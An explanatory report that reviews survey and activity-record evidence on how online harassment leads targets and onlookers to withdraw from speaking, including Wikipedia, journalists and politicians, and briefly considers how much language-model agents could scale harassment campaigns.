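# Automated Harassment and Silenced Speakers: How Much Could Language Models Add?

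## How harassment silences people, and how silence is measured

Targeted harassment is repeated hostile messages or acts aimed at a particular person, by one attacker or by many. It includes insults, threats, false accusations, publishing the person's home address and spreading their private pictures. It is a campaign when someone coordinates it, whether through volunteers, paid staff or software.

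Some targets of harassment respond by saying less. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or reading because they fear what may follow. Chen's *Book review* (2026) recounts that the idea became prominent through US Supreme Court cases of the 1950s and 1960s that struck down overreaching anti-communist laws. Those cases concerned threats from the state, whereas harassment usually comes from private people. In *Online Abuse, Chilling Effects, and Human Rights*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney complains that courts and critics worry that a law against harassment will chill speech, but have been slow to notice the speech that harassment has already chilled. Penney adds that silencing the victim is often the main motive for the abuse.

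Withdrawal means any measurable retreat from speaking. In the mildest form, a person stops posting about one topic but continues posting about everything else. Others post less or leave a platform altogether. Some quit a public role, such as a newspaper column or a council seat, and some never take one up. The last form is the hardest to detect because a person who decides against standing for office leaves no resignation or drop in activity to record.

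People can also withdraw in one way but not in others. In a survey of 1,296 US internet users, Penney and the law professor Danielle Citron asked separately about time spent online, writing on certain topics, sharing one's own work and contributing to social networks. Someone who stops writing about abortion and starts writing about gardening has withdrawn in only one of these ways, and a simple count of posts would not show the change.

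### Why targets and onlookers go quiet

Fear is the most obvious reason harassment silences people. An attacker who writes that he knows where a woman lives gives her grounds to expect violence, and saying less is an easy precaution. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that persistent personal abuse silences people effectively because it causes fear, anxiety and severe distress, and because the threatened punishment seems intense, close and likely. Fear of violence is also common among the general public. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, reports a US survey of 813 people in which 65% said they were afraid to speak freely. The reason they gave most often was violence (42%), followed by tension with family and friends (37%) and being perceived in a certain way (33%). The survey measured stated fears, and people who are afraid may still post.

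Harassment also takes up the target's time. Even if she believes none of the threats, she has to read them or find somebody else to do it. She blocks accounts, reports posts, warns her employer and keeps copies in case the police ask. At some point posting is no longer worth the work. Silencing someone this way depends more on the number of messages than on their credibility, so a thousand feeble messages could wear down a person who fears none of them.

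A target who feels safe from the attackers may still fear how everyone else will react. Readers may believe the accusations, an employer may decide that the trouble is not worth it, and friends may keep their distance.

An onlooker is someone who sees another person harassed. Onlookers may fall silent even though nobody has threatened them, because they infer that they would probably be treated the same way. Penney describes how, on a social network full of organised trolls, some users might go quiet because speaking there risks disapproval, while others might assume abuse is normal there and join in. Since a public campaign can have thousands of onlookers for each target, even a small effect on each onlooker could account for most of the lost speech.

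### Deterrence, conformity and the spiral of silence

The standard legal account treats chilling as deterrence. Penney traces it to a 1978 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who called his theory "just a branch of decision theory". In this account, a person speaks only when *b* is greater than *p* × *c*, where *b* is the value of speaking to her, *p* is the probability that she will be punished, and *c* is the harm the punishment would do her. Vague laws chill speech because they raise *p* even for lawful remarks.

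Penney objects that people seldom behave this way. Most know little about what the law forbids, and research on deterrence finds modest to negligible effects unless punishment is severe, swift and nearly certain. He explains chilling as conformity instead. A person who is unsure whether a remark is safe does what she thinks others would do in her place, sometimes without noticing the decision. On this view, chilling changes what people say as well as how much, because they move towards opinions that seem acceptable. Interviewed in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Penney named four conditions that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, a personal threat, and the power or authority of whoever is behind it.

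The two accounts mostly agree about the direct target of harassment. Penney accepts that personal threats meet the conditions under which deterrence works. The disagreement matters more for onlookers. Deterrence predicts that an onlooker at little risk of attack will carry on as before, while conformity predicts that she may speak less anyway if people around her seem to have chosen silence.

Penney's evidence that personal threats chill speech most comes from a survey of hypothetical scenarios. Respondents said a new law on online speech would chill them least, surveillance more, and a legal threat sent to them personally most. He draws a curve through these results that rises with the degree of personalisation. The ordering is informative, but the curve adds little, since a quadratic can pass through any three averages. The scenarios also differ in more than personalisation, because a legal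 threat is more specific and more alarming than a statute. The personal threat in the survey was a legal one, so applying the result to tailored abuse relies on an analogy, though a plausible one.

The spiral of silence is an older theory of how people can fall silent without being threatened. *The Spiral of Silence* (Noelle-Neumann, 1974) proposed that people fear isolation more than being wrong. They watch which opinions are gaining support, and they speak less when their own seems to be losing it. Their silence makes that opinion look even less popular, which discourages others who hold it from speaking.

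To test this, Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which the other passengers were discussing a controversial subject. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 53% of those who welcomed it were willing to join in, compared with 28% of those who saw it as a danger, even though the second group was larger (388 people to 229). On two topics, however, a minority of roughly a fifth was at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long struggle can leave behind a "hard core" of people who no longer fear isolation. Veteran activists may be like this, in which case harassment would silence newcomers most easily.

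Later research finds a small effect. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. The correlation between how much support people perceived for their opinion and how readily they expressed it was 0.10, so perceived support explains about 1% of the variation in speaking out. The correlation was no weaker online. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched them directly. So the opinions of strangers probably do little to silence most people in ordinary political talk, though this may not hold for someone facing four hundred hostile replies.

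In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the spiral of silence from chilling effects by what people fear. In the spiral, people fear social isolation, while in the paper's definition of chilling they fear later repercussions from their digital traces. Harassment can provoke both fears at once. The spiral matters for automation because, if people respond to how many opponents they appear to have, anyone who can make ten critics look like a thousand may silence someone without threatening them.

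### Share, depth and duration

Three quantities describe how people withdraw from speaking: the share of a group who withdraw at all, the depth of their withdrawal (how much of their usual speech they give up), and its duration. Surveys are good for measuring the share, while activity records are better for depth and duration.

The percentage of people who retreat after harassment is hard to interpret without knowing which group it refers to and what counts as retreat. Ten per cent of all internet users is far more people than ten per cent of harassment victims. A survey may also count someone who skipped one argument the same as someone who closed all her accounts.

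Duration can matter more than the other two. A person who halves her posting for four weeks loses two weeks' worth of speech, while a person who leaves for good loses fifty-two weeks' worth in the first year, or 26 times as much. Permanent departures may therefore make up much of the total loss even if they are too rare for a survey of ordinary size to detect.

### The missing comparison

Only part of any fall in activity comes from the harassment. Researchers want to measure the added withdrawal, which is the withdrawal beyond what would have happened without the harassment, but nobody can observe that baseline. Penney told Hendrix that researchers once had little choice but to ask people what they would have said if the threat had not existed. People are bad at answering that question accurately.

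Comparing a person's posts before and after harassment can overstate its effect, because other things also change how much people post. In an invented example, a local reporter posts 60 times in the four weeks before an election. Strangers then start to harass her, and she posts 30 times in the next four weeks. But with the election over, she would have had less to write about anyway. Ten reporters on similar beats, whom nobody harassed, went from 60 posts to 42 on average. By that comparison, she would have written 42 posts without the harassment, so it reduced her output by 12 posts, or 29%. The before-and-after drop of 30 posts is two and a half times that reduction.

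Real data have the same problem, because people tend to attract abuse when they are most visible. *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023) found that editors were unusually active around the time they received a toxic comment. Activity peaked 24 hours before the comment, when more than 40% of them were editing, and was likely to fall afterwards with or without the toxic comment. The researchers therefore compared these editors with others who had received a non-toxic comment and had the same average activity over the previous 100 days. This accounts for the general decline but not for every difference between the groups. For example, an editor in a bitter dispute is more likely to receive abuse and may have been about to give up anyway.

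The comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the ten other reporters saw what happened to their colleague and grew cautious, each writing 42 posts instead of the 48 they would have written without the harassment. Measured against 48, she has lost 18 posts and each of them has lost 6. Together these onlookers have lost 60 posts, more than three times her loss, but the study would record their loss as zero.

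Any measure of silence also needs a baseline, and Festic and colleagues distinguish between comparing a person with her own usual behaviour and comparing her with other people. The two comparisons can give different results, as they did in the group's own experiment on surveillance. A woman who has lived with abuse for years may be no quieter this month than last, because she went quiet long ago. Random assignment would solve much of this problem, but researchers cannot ethically subject people to a real harassment campaign, so experiments use milder substitutes.

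### What software could take over

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, and it can write messages on request. An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions by itself over many steps, such as searching the web and posting. Some models are open-weight, so people can download the files and run them privately, where the developer can't monitor them. A harassment campaign run by hand needs people at all hours to write the abuse, maintain a set of accounts, and read and answer what the target says. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect coordinated groups of agents, which they call swarms, to be able to do all of this cheaply, using thousands of invented personas that adapt to the target's responses. They warn that a target may have left public life before a platform's staff can tell the campaign from genuine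 criticism, but they present this as a projection and report no such case. Somebody still has to want the target silenced, and the gain from extra volume depends on the delivery rate, which is the share of abusive messages the target sees after filters, blocks and account removals. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes true swarms from simple botnets and from fake personas that people direct. It concludes that the components of swarms are already emerging, but that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed".

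## What targets say in surveys

The share of harassment targets who say in surveys that they have gone quiet ranges from 3% to about 60%, depending largely on whom researchers ask and what they count as withdrawal.

### Women in public life

In 2025 UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of activists, journalists and people who write about human rights. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers sent out the questionnaire in five languages through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, and used snowballing, in which respondents recruit others. The sample was not random, and the researchers warn that the results are not generalisable. Of the 1,588 people who answered the first question, 874 answered all the key ones, including 641 women from 119 countries. Seventy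 per cent of the women had experienced online violence while doing their work, a category that includes everything from insults to stalking, fake sexual images and the publication of home addresses.

In the survey's second brief, also titled *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 41% of the women said that online violence had caused them to censor themselves on social media, and 19% said it had caused them to do so in their work. A quarter had gone to the police, and 15% had taken legal action.

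The percentages cover everyone who answered, including women who had experienced no online violence. Among journalists, 45% of 351 women (about 159) censored themselves on social media, and 75% of 354 (about 265) had experienced online violence. If everyone who self-censored was also a target, 60% of targets did so. The true share could be lower, because women who had only seen colleagues attacked might also have reported censoring themselves.

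When a partly overlapping group of 714 women journalists was asked the same question in 2020, 30% said they self-censored, compared with 45% in 2025. The share who had experienced online violence barely changed, from 73% to 75%, so an increase in targets can't explain the rise, but more serious abuse could. Over the same period, the share of women journalists who linked an offline attack or offline harassment to online violence rose from 20% to 42%. *Online Harassment Isn’t Growing*, from Pew Charitable Trusts, summarises a 2020 Pew Research Center survey that found a similar pattern among US adults: 41% had experienced online harassment, about the same as in 2017, but the abuse had become more severe.

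The other possible explanation for the rise is that a different mix of journalists answered in 2025. The researchers' significance test can't rule this out, because it treats both groups as random samples, and neither was. By a simple calculation, a different mix would explain the whole rise if self-censoring journalists' odds of answering, relative to other journalists', were about 1.9 times as high in 2025 as in 2020. That would be a large shift for two surveys that recruited in much the same way and invited some of the same people, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

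The survey also asked the women whether, to the best of their knowledge, any of the online abuse they had experienced had involved AI. Of the 558 women who answered, 24% said yes, including 30% of writers and other public communicators, 28% of human rights defenders and activists, and 19% of journalists. A yes could refer to a single incident of any kind, at any time. It also rests on the woman's own judgement, and while a fake nude image is often easy to recognise as AI, an insult written by a language model looks like one written by a person. The wording would also cover a recommendation algorithm that spread somebody else's abuse. Only about 6% of the women reported deepfakes or manipulated images of themselves, so at least 90 of the roughly 133 women who answered yes must have meant something else. The 24% therefore can't be used to estimate how often language models write abuse. The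 two briefs also don't compare self-censorship between women who reported AI-assisted abuse and women who reported only abuse without AI, which is the comparison that would matter most here.

### Lower figures from random samples

Finland has some of the best survey data on professionals. In spring 2020 researchers invited a random half of the research and teaching staff at five universities to take part in a survey, and 2,492 people responded, about half of those invited. Oksanen reports in *The price of speaking out* that those who declined did not differ much from respondents in age or gender. Thirty per cent of the academics had experienced online harassment connected with their work in the previous six months. In *Self-censorship among online harassment targets*, Celuch, Oksa and colleagues (2023) combined these academics with representative samples of 510 local politicians and 695 media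 professionals. Such harassment had affected 64% of the politicians and 58% of the media professionals.

Celuch's *Facing online harassment* reports that almost 20% of the harassed people in each profession censored themselves, by reducing their public presence or avoiding controversial topics. More than half ignored the abuse. Targets responded in nearly the same way across professions, but harassment was much more common in some professions than in others. Multiplying each profession's harassment rate by the share of its targets who censored themselves gives the share of the whole profession that did so: about 13% of local politicians, 12% of media professionals and 6% of academics.

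In Finland, one harassed media worker in five withdraws, compared with up to three in five women journalists in the UN Women survey. The surveys' different dates explain some of the gap, but even in 2020, the UN Women survey's predecessor implied a rate of up to 41% among targets. The Finnish sample also includes men, and Finland is a safer place to be a journalist than many of the 119 countries in the UN Women survey. The Finnish questions concerned recent harassment, while the UN Women survey set no time limit. The UN Women questionnaire also circulated through networks concerned with journalists' safety, so it would tend to reach people who had suffered online violence. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences matters. For a typical professional in a rich democracy, 20% is the better starting point.

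The most useful probability sample of the general public is American and ten years old. *Online Harassment, Digital Abuse, and Cyberstalking in America* (Lenhart, Ybarra and colleagues, 2016) reports telephone interviews with 3,002 internet users aged 15 and over, carried out for the research institute Data & Society. Twenty-seven per cent had at some point decided not to post something because they feared harassment. The figure was 34% among those who had seen harassment online and 10% among those who had not. Since 72% of users had seen some, witnesses made up about nine in ten of those who had held back a post.

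Many of the witnesses were also targets, and people who spend more time online both see more abuse and have more posts to withhold, so the survey is weaker evidence that onlookers fall silent than it appears. Lenhart and colleagues say they do not know whether seeing abuse or withholding posts came first.

More recent population surveys cover harassment better than silence. Celuch describes an autumn 2022 survey of adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Between 32% (France) and 48% (Finland) had recently experienced online harassment, and around 90% of those targets had tried to oppose the attacker, most often by blocking the account. Celuch suggests that public professionals ignore abuse more often because they feel obliged to let people discuss their work. Targets can both block an attacker and withdraw, so the 90% figure doesn't show how many went quiet. According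 to the Committee for Public Information's *Academic Freedom* (2026), a late 2025 survey of Finnish researchers found that harassment was one of the main problems for academic freedom.

### Small retreats are common and departures are rare

German literary writers answered the most detailed questions about what they had given up. Wegner, Prommer and Collado Seidel (2020), in *Free Speech Under Pressure*, emailed a questionnaire to the roughly 800 members of the German branch of PEN, the international writers' association, and also tried to reach members of writers' unions. They got 526 replies, and 273 of these writers had experienced harassment, insults or attacks, online or in person. Of the 273:

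- 36% had reduced or avoided social media
- 21% wrote less about sensitive themes
- 12% wrote less on controversial subjects
- 3% had stopped writing about sensitive matters
- 2% had passed a subject to a colleague.

The writers seem to have cut back where they had least to lose. Hardly anyone gave up a subject, which for a novelist might mean giving up a book. The UN Women figures show the same pattern, with twice as many women self-censoring on social media as at work. Some of what the German survey counted may not be a loss. In that survey, 23% of the harassed writers said they now assessed events and issues with greater care, which could be timidity or better research.

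Sixty per cent of the harassed writers said they felt encouraged in their work and would not be intimidated. Respondents could tick several answers, so some of these people had also left social media. Agreeing with the statement is flattering for a member of a free-speech organisation, and the statement describes a feeling rather than any extra writing. Still, harassment does make some people more determined. The paper's figures also contain an error somewhere. It reports that 15% of all 526 respondents, or about 79 people, cut back on social media, but the 36% of the 273 harassed writers who did so already come to 98.

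Ordinary internet users seem readier to leave. In the Data & Society survey, 21% of victims, or about 5% of all internet users, said they had stopped using social media to protect themselves. "Victims" here means only the 673 people who considered their experience harassment or abuse. Many others had experienced the same behaviour without calling it that, and they were probably less likely to leave. Another 21% of victims had created a new profile under a different name, which lets a person keep speaking but without their old audience or reputation.

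The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, surveyed 3,845 editors in 2015. Among those who had witnessed harassment, 20% had stopped contributing for a while, 17% had considered giving up and 5% had stopped permanently. If the temporary breaks lasted four weeks on average, and everyone had previously edited at the same rate, the 5% who left would account for about three-quarters of the editing lost in the first year.

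The survey was voluntary, and its figures on types of harassment were badly wrong. Readers worked this out in the comments under *Harassment survey 2015* (2016) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. One found it incredible that the published percentages implied 891 editors had experienced revenge porn, the sharing of intimate pictures without consent. Another explained that for the first two days the form had forced people to enter a number for every type of harassment, and that the foundation had counted those who entered zero as victims. The proof used the fact that if every answer lies between *m* and *M* and the average is *μ*, the variance cannot exceed (*M* − *μ*)(*μ* − *m*). The published averages and standard deviations for hacking and revenge porn broke this limit for answers between 1 and 100, so some answers must have been below 1. The mistake concerned the types of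 harassment, not the questions about stopping, but it is a reason to treat all the survey's figures as rough.

### Who withdraws most

Survey results differ most on gender. In the Data & Society survey, 29% of women and 26% of men had held back a post, a statistically insignificant difference. Among respondents under 30, however, the shares were 41% of women and 33% of men. Celuch and colleagues found that harassed women in Finland were more likely than harassed men to censor themselves. Wegner and colleagues found no gender difference in how many German writers cut back on social media. But they cite work by Stahel and Schoen (2019) in which female journalists were more likely than male journalists to respond with avoidance, which can include thoughts of leaving the profession.

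*Three Dimensions of Gendered Online Abuse* (2021) reports a January 2016 survey of 287 of the 349 members of the Swedish parliament. Members rated how often they received offensive comments and how often they had considered resigning, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Among men, moving from no offensive comments to very frequent ones was associated with a 1.9-point rise in thoughts of resigning. Among women, the researchers found no statistically significant link. In interviews with 48 members, however, most of those who felt that abuse limited what they could post were women. They named migration, integration and gender equality as subjects that they or their colleagues avoided.

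The male effect is small. The average man scored 4.6 for offensive comments, which corresponds to less than one point on the resignation scale. The result was significant for men and not for women, but that alone doesn't show that the sexes differ, especially with fewer than 300 people split into two groups. A real effect on women might also be missed because, as the researchers point out, a woman who avoids subjects that attract abuse will receive less of it. She would then appear in the data with little abuse and no wish to resign, although abuse had already changed what she says. The researchers also suggest that the women who reach parliament may be unusually thick-skinned, having had a harder time getting there. The Swedish results are consistent with women adapting within the job while men think about leaving it, but one survey with weak correlations can't establish that.

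| Group | Share reporting withdrawal | Gender | Minority status | Profession or visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in public life, 119 countries, 2025 (Posetti and colleagues) | 41% self-censor on social media, 19% at work | Figures cover women only | No breakdown yet | On social media: public communicators 50%, journalists 45%, activists 43% |
| US internet users, 2016 (Lenhart and colleagues) | 27% have held back a post | Women 29%, men 26%; under 30, women 41%, men 33% | Lesbian, gay and bisexual users 57%, heterosexual users 26% | No figure |
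| German literary writers, 2018 (Wegner and colleagues) | 36% of harassed writers cut back on social media | No difference | No difference by migration background | No figure |
| Finnish academics, local politicians and media staff, 2020 (Celuch and colleagues; Celuch) | Almost 20% of harassed people self-censor | Women more | Minority academics more often targets | Same rate in each profession; visible people more |
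| Swedish members of parliament, 2016 (*Three Dimensions of Gendered Online Abuse*) | No overall share | Men: abuse linked to thoughts of resigning. Women: more self-censorship in interviews | Ethnic and sexual minorities describe severe abuse | No figure |

The widest gap in the table is between heterosexual Americans and lesbian, gay and bisexual Americans. This is partly because the second group experiences much more harassment (31% had been cyberstalked, against 7%), but Lenhart and colleagues found that its victims also held back more than other victims. The same report is inconsistent on race. According to the text, Black users were more likely than White users to hold back posts, but the figures in the table are 23% for Black users and 28% for White users. The German writers with a migration background had experienced somewhat more attacks than the others (59% against 52%) but were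 no more likely to leave social media. Minority status seems to affect who becomes a target more reliably than how targets respond.

Oksanen reports that Finnish academics who appeared in the media every month or posted on social media every week were roughly twice as likely to become targets, and Celuch and colleagues found more self-censorship among harassed people with a higher public profile. So the people who withdraw tend to have large audiences, and a count of silenced people will understate how much the public stops hearing. The differences between professions in the UN Women survey are weaker evidence. Only 121 public communicators answered, which even in a random sample would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and women could choose more than one profession.

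More frequent and more severe harassment was also associated with more self-censorship in Finland. *Unraveling the Digital Threat* (2024) found the same association among South Korean journalists, and also linked such harassment to reduced public engagement. The Swedish paper quotes a survey of US mayors by Herrick and Franklin (2019), who suspected that "the constant attacks that wear down mayors" hurt political ambition most.

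Support at work may protect people. Finnish university staff who felt supported by their colleagues censored themselves less. Among politicians and media professionals, self-censorship was instead linked to support from their closest supervisor. Celuch and colleagues measured support and self-censorship at the same time, so they can't tell whether one caused the other. A supportive editor may keep a reporter writing, but a reporter who has stopped taking on difficult stories may also come to feel that nobody backs her. The effect of support is worth testing by experiment, since employers can change how they treat targets much faster than anyone can change how strangers behave.

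### What the answers leave out

Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to reply. Suppose that 20% of journalists censor themselves, and that they are three times as likely as other journalists to fill in a survey about online abuse. The survey would then find that 43% censor themselves. Opt-in surveys can also lose people partway through. In the UN Women survey, 45% of those who started failed to answer all the key questions. They may have had nothing to report, or they may have found the questions too painful, and these two explanations would bias the result in opposite directions.

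Surveys undercount withdrawal when they miss people who have already left. Imagine 100 harassed councillors, of whom 10 resign. A year later, researchers survey the 90 who remain, and 18 say they avoid certain subjects. The published figure would be 20%, although 28 of the original 100 have either resigned or avoid certain subjects. The Swedish study could question only sitting members. The UN Women survey did reach at least one woman who had left, a journalist and community organiser who resigned in December 2023 and wrote that she was living on rice porridge. Surveys also miss the stories that nobody writes. Francesca Donner, who edits the publication *The Persistent*, told UN Women that the fear of an attack comes up when deciding whether to run a story.

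None of these surveys measured how long people stayed quiet. The 27% of Americans who had held back a post "at some point" may have done so only once. In the same survey, 13% of victims said they had stopped going online to protect themselves, but the survey covered only internet users, so these victims must have either come back online or not stopped completely.

The word "self-censorship" can also cover everyday politeness. Wegner and colleagues cite a Council of Europe survey of 940 journalists that defined it as controlling what one says or does to avoid annoying or offending others, without official instructions to do so. By that definition, 63% of the journalists censored themselves. Wegner and colleagues also cite PEN America's 2017 survey of harassed writers and journalists, which reported that 67% had a severe reaction, but this figure combined people who feared for their safety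 with people who had held back work or deleted their accounts for good.

Other surveys ask only about inclinations, so they don't show how many people acted on them. In *Hass im Netz*, a representative German survey from 2019 that Wegner and colleagues discuss, 54% of internet users said that hate speech made them less inclined to reveal their political views online, and 47% said it made them less inclined to join debates. People don't always act on such inclinations. Among the Wikipedia editors, for every one who had stopped contributing, more than three had only considered it.

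## What activity records show: how much people withdraw, and for how long

Surveys depend on memory and on who chooses to answer, but platforms and election offices record what people did. Researchers can use these records to compare a person's activity before and after abuse, and to detect drops in activity too small for anyone to mention in a questionnaire. However, the records don't show why people withdrew, and they cover people only after they begin to take part.

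### One toxic comment on Wikipedia

The largest of these studies is the Wikipedia one mentioned earlier, *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier analysed all 57 million comments made over 20 years on the user talk pages of 8.5 million editors in the six most active language editions. Editors use these pages to write to a particular editor, so an insult there has a clear target. The data include comments that the target later deleted, but don't show whether the target read every comment.

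The researchers scored each comment with Perspective, Google software that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six scales, meaning that about eight in ten raters would call it toxic. Most recipients got only one such comment, so the results mostly describe the effect of a single insult, which is far milder than targeted harassment.

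Smirnov and his co-authors counted active days, meaning days on which an editor made at least one edit. For each recipient, they picked a toxic comment at random and counted her active days in the 100 days before it and the 100 days after. For the comparison editors, they counted active days around a non-toxic comment. Busy editors attract more insults, so to make the two groups about equally active, the researchers chose the comparison group using the probability that an editor with *N* edits receives at least one toxic comment. This probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the probability that any one edit draws a toxic comment.

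The loss is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

Δ = (After toxic − Before toxic) − (After non-toxic − Before non-toxic)

Suppose that recipients of toxic comments went from 20 active days to 18.5, while the comparison editors went from 20 to 19.7. The first group lost 1.5 days and the second lost 0.3, so Δ would be −1.2, which is the actual result for English.

| Language edition | Change in active days over 100 days (Δ) | Recipients of toxic comments |
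|---|---|---|
| English | −1.2 | 36,332 |
| German | −0.5 | 10,346 |
| French | −1.9 | 2,239 |
| Spanish | −0.6 | 2,446 |
| Italian | −0.3 | 3,567 |
| Russian | −1.2 | 1,134 |

All six losses are statistically significant, though the Italian one only barely (*p* = 0.023). The differences between languages may not be meaningful, because a score of 0.8 may not represent the same degree of rudeness in Italian as in French. More severe comments were associated with larger losses. Mistakes by the scoring software probably made the estimates too low. To check this, the researchers removed one active day from each of a group of real editing histories and then mislabelled some of the editors. Their method generally estimated a loss of less than a day.

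Smirnov and colleagues multiplied the loss per editor by the number of people who had ever received a toxic comment, and estimated a total loss of 265 human-years for English Wikipedia. That total implies about 80,000 recipients, more than twice as many as in the table. The estimate also counts each active day as a full day of work, though the editor may have made only one minor correction that day.

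### Small averages and permanent departures

An average loss of 1.2 active days in 100 can lead to very different losses over a year, depending on whether editors take short breaks or leave for good. If 100 editors are each normally active on 20 days in every 100, that average means they lose 120 active days between them. Each might have taken about a day off, or six might have left for good while the other 94 carried on as before. After a year, the total loss would still be 120 days in the first case, but 438 in the second.

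When researchers plotted the Wikipedia histories of 50 randomly chosen recipients of toxic comments, some seemed unaffected, some paused and some never edited again. In the English edition, 47% of all editors leave after their first edit, but the risk falls to 0.7% for those who have made 100 edits. In all six editions, editors were more likely to leave after a toxic comment, however many edits they had already made. Newcomers reacted most, and those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue. If 53% of newcomers normally go on to a second edit, a reduction of that size would leave about 29%.

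Most of the newcomers lost this way would not have stayed long. By projection from the two English figures, only about one new editor in 25 ever reaches 100 edits. But nobody can tell at the first edit which newcomers will become regulars, so abuse aimed at all newcomers will drive some of those future regulars away.

To estimate the effect of more abuse, the researchers simulated English Wikipedia. Simulated editors joined at the same daily rate as real ones had over 2,000 days, and then edited at random intervals. After each edit, an editor left with probability *T* × *a* + (1 − *T*) × *b*, where *a* is the leaving rate observed at that stage after a toxic comment, *b* is the rate without one, and *T* is the level of toxicity, from 0 to 1. With *T* at 1, the number of editors eventually fell almost to zero.

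In another version, every newcomer received a toxic comment after each of their first two edits and only the usual level of abuse after that. This also cut the number of active editors significantly. If the 1.8-fold reduction applied separately at each edit, fewer than a third as many newcomers would continue past the second. This version is the most relevant to automation, because such an attack would depend on reaching every newcomer promptly rather than on writing clever comments.

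The simulation is only as accurate as the leaving rates the researchers put into it. It also assumes that newcomers would react just as badly to an insult if everyone received one, and that Wikipedia's administrators would do nothing about the attack.

### Why the researchers call it an association

An early version of the Wikipedia paper was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*. The published title replaces "reduce" with "are associated with reduced". The weaker wording is right, because a wider dispute could still explain both the toxic comments and the fall in activity.

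The same problem probably affects newcomers even more. People often insult a new editor because they dislike her edit, and they may delete the edit as well. Earlier research cited by Smirnov and colleagues found that having contributions rejected discourages newcomers, so the rejection must cause some of the departures that follow a toxic comment.

Still, the insult probably causes some of the withdrawal. The researchers point out that in Wikipedia's 2015 survey, editors reported stopping because of harassment. The larger losses after worse comments are also consistent with a causal effect, although a fiercer dispute would produce both worse insults and more departures.

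### Politicians who post less or leave office

Politicians can't quit public life as easily as a newcomer can quit Wikipedia, but some post less after abuse. Belschner's *Online toxicity and political equality* describes a study, conducted with Linn Sandberg, of all 875,028 messages in public Twitter conversations between citizens and candidates during Germany's 2021 federal election. Candidates who received a steady stream of toxic replies tweeted less afterwards. The drop occurred mostly among right-wing candidates and those who wrote toxic tweets themselves, two overlapping groups.

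In an earlier analysis of the same election, *The Cost of Doing Politics Online*, Belschner (2023) found that candidates who received severe toxicity tweeted about 15% less "in the following days". Belschner used difference-in-differences, which follows the same logic as the Wikipedia formula by subtracting the change among unaffected candidates from the change among affected ones. A candidate who usually tweets ten times a day and cuts back by 15% for a week posts about ten fewer tweets.

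Belschner suggests that toxicity may act partly as a corrective, since politicians who are toxic themselves either moderate their tone or tweet less. If the missing tweets were mostly abusive, the public lost little, but a count of tweets doesn't show whether they were. As on Wikipedia, the abuse may also have come during a peak of activity, in which case tweeting would have fallen anyway.

Leaving office is a much bigger step than skipping a few tweets. In *Toll of Trolls*, Jarman linked about 14 million tweets directed at 1,247 US state legislators to their career decisions in the elections from 2018. Few state legislators have staff to screen their messages, so they are more likely than national politicians to see the abuse. Jarman measured the hostility each legislator received in the six months before the deadline for entering a race. The legislator could then run for re-election, run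 for a different office or leave.

Women received nearly twice as much gendered hostility as men, such as sexist insults and remarks about their looks. Yet they were less likely than men to leave office in connection with hostility, gendered or not. Overall, women left in 207 of 1,071 decisions (19%) and men in 562 of 2,327 (24%).

The finding about hostility is weaker than it looks. In Jarman's main model, men who faced more hostility were more likely to leave than to run for a different office, while the reverse was true for women. But only about 9% of decisions were to run for a different office. About two-thirds were to seek re-election, and hostility made no statistically significant difference to the choice between seeking re-election and leaving, either by itself or in combination with gender. However, Jarman reports that a simpler model comparing leaving with running for any office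 confirmed the main result.

Running for a different office can also mean either withdrawing or seeking a more prominent role. A woman who moves from the state legislature to a county board may want a quieter life, while one who runs for Congress clearly doesn't. Jarman found that women facing hostility were more likely than men to run for both higher and lower offices rather than leave. In a survey by Kjøller and Pedersen (2025), which Jarman cites, women politicians were twice as willing as men to accept lower pay in exchange for less harassment.

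Jarman's definition of hostility is broad enough to include dismissive remarks and calls to resign. One example tweet only accuses a legislator of wrecking negotiations for political reasons. A legislator who is becoming unpopular will receive more messages like these, and may leave because she expects to lose rather than because of the hostility. The sample includes only legislators whose first names begin with A to I, because Twitter ended researchers' free access while Jarman was collecting data in alphabetical order. This probably has little effect on the results, since the missing legislators had a similar mix of gender, party and race.

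People who stay in office after abuse may still speak less freely. Jarman cites work by Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) in which women state legislators who had been targets reported more reluctance to use social media, give interviews and hold public events. Similarly, in the survey of the Swedish parliament, abuse was associated with thoughts of resigning among men, while women more often described avoiding subjects. Neither study is conclusive, but they used different methods in different countries, so their agreement makes it more believable that men tend to leave and women tend to adapt.

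### The people who never ran

Jarman attributes the women's resilience to selection. Women who consider a political career expect abuse and discrimination, and those unwilling to put up with it may never run. The women in the data have already decided the job is worth the abuse.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the records. Suppose 100 women and 100 men would like to run for office, and 30 in each group would give up politics if they were harassed. Twenty of those women and five of those men foresee the abuse and never run. If everyone else runs, wins and is harassed, 10 of the 80 women in office leave (12.5%), as do 25 of the 95 men (26%). Harassment has removed 30 people from each group, but men would seem about twice as likely to be driven out because the records omit the 20 women and five men who never ran.

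Belschner gives a similar warning about the German candidates. The data include only people who used Twitter and then withdrew, and exclude private messages. Surveys suggest that women politicians find toxicity more threatening than men do, even though they do not receive more toxic public replies. Belschner suggests that women may therefore censor themselves before they receive any abuse that researchers could count.

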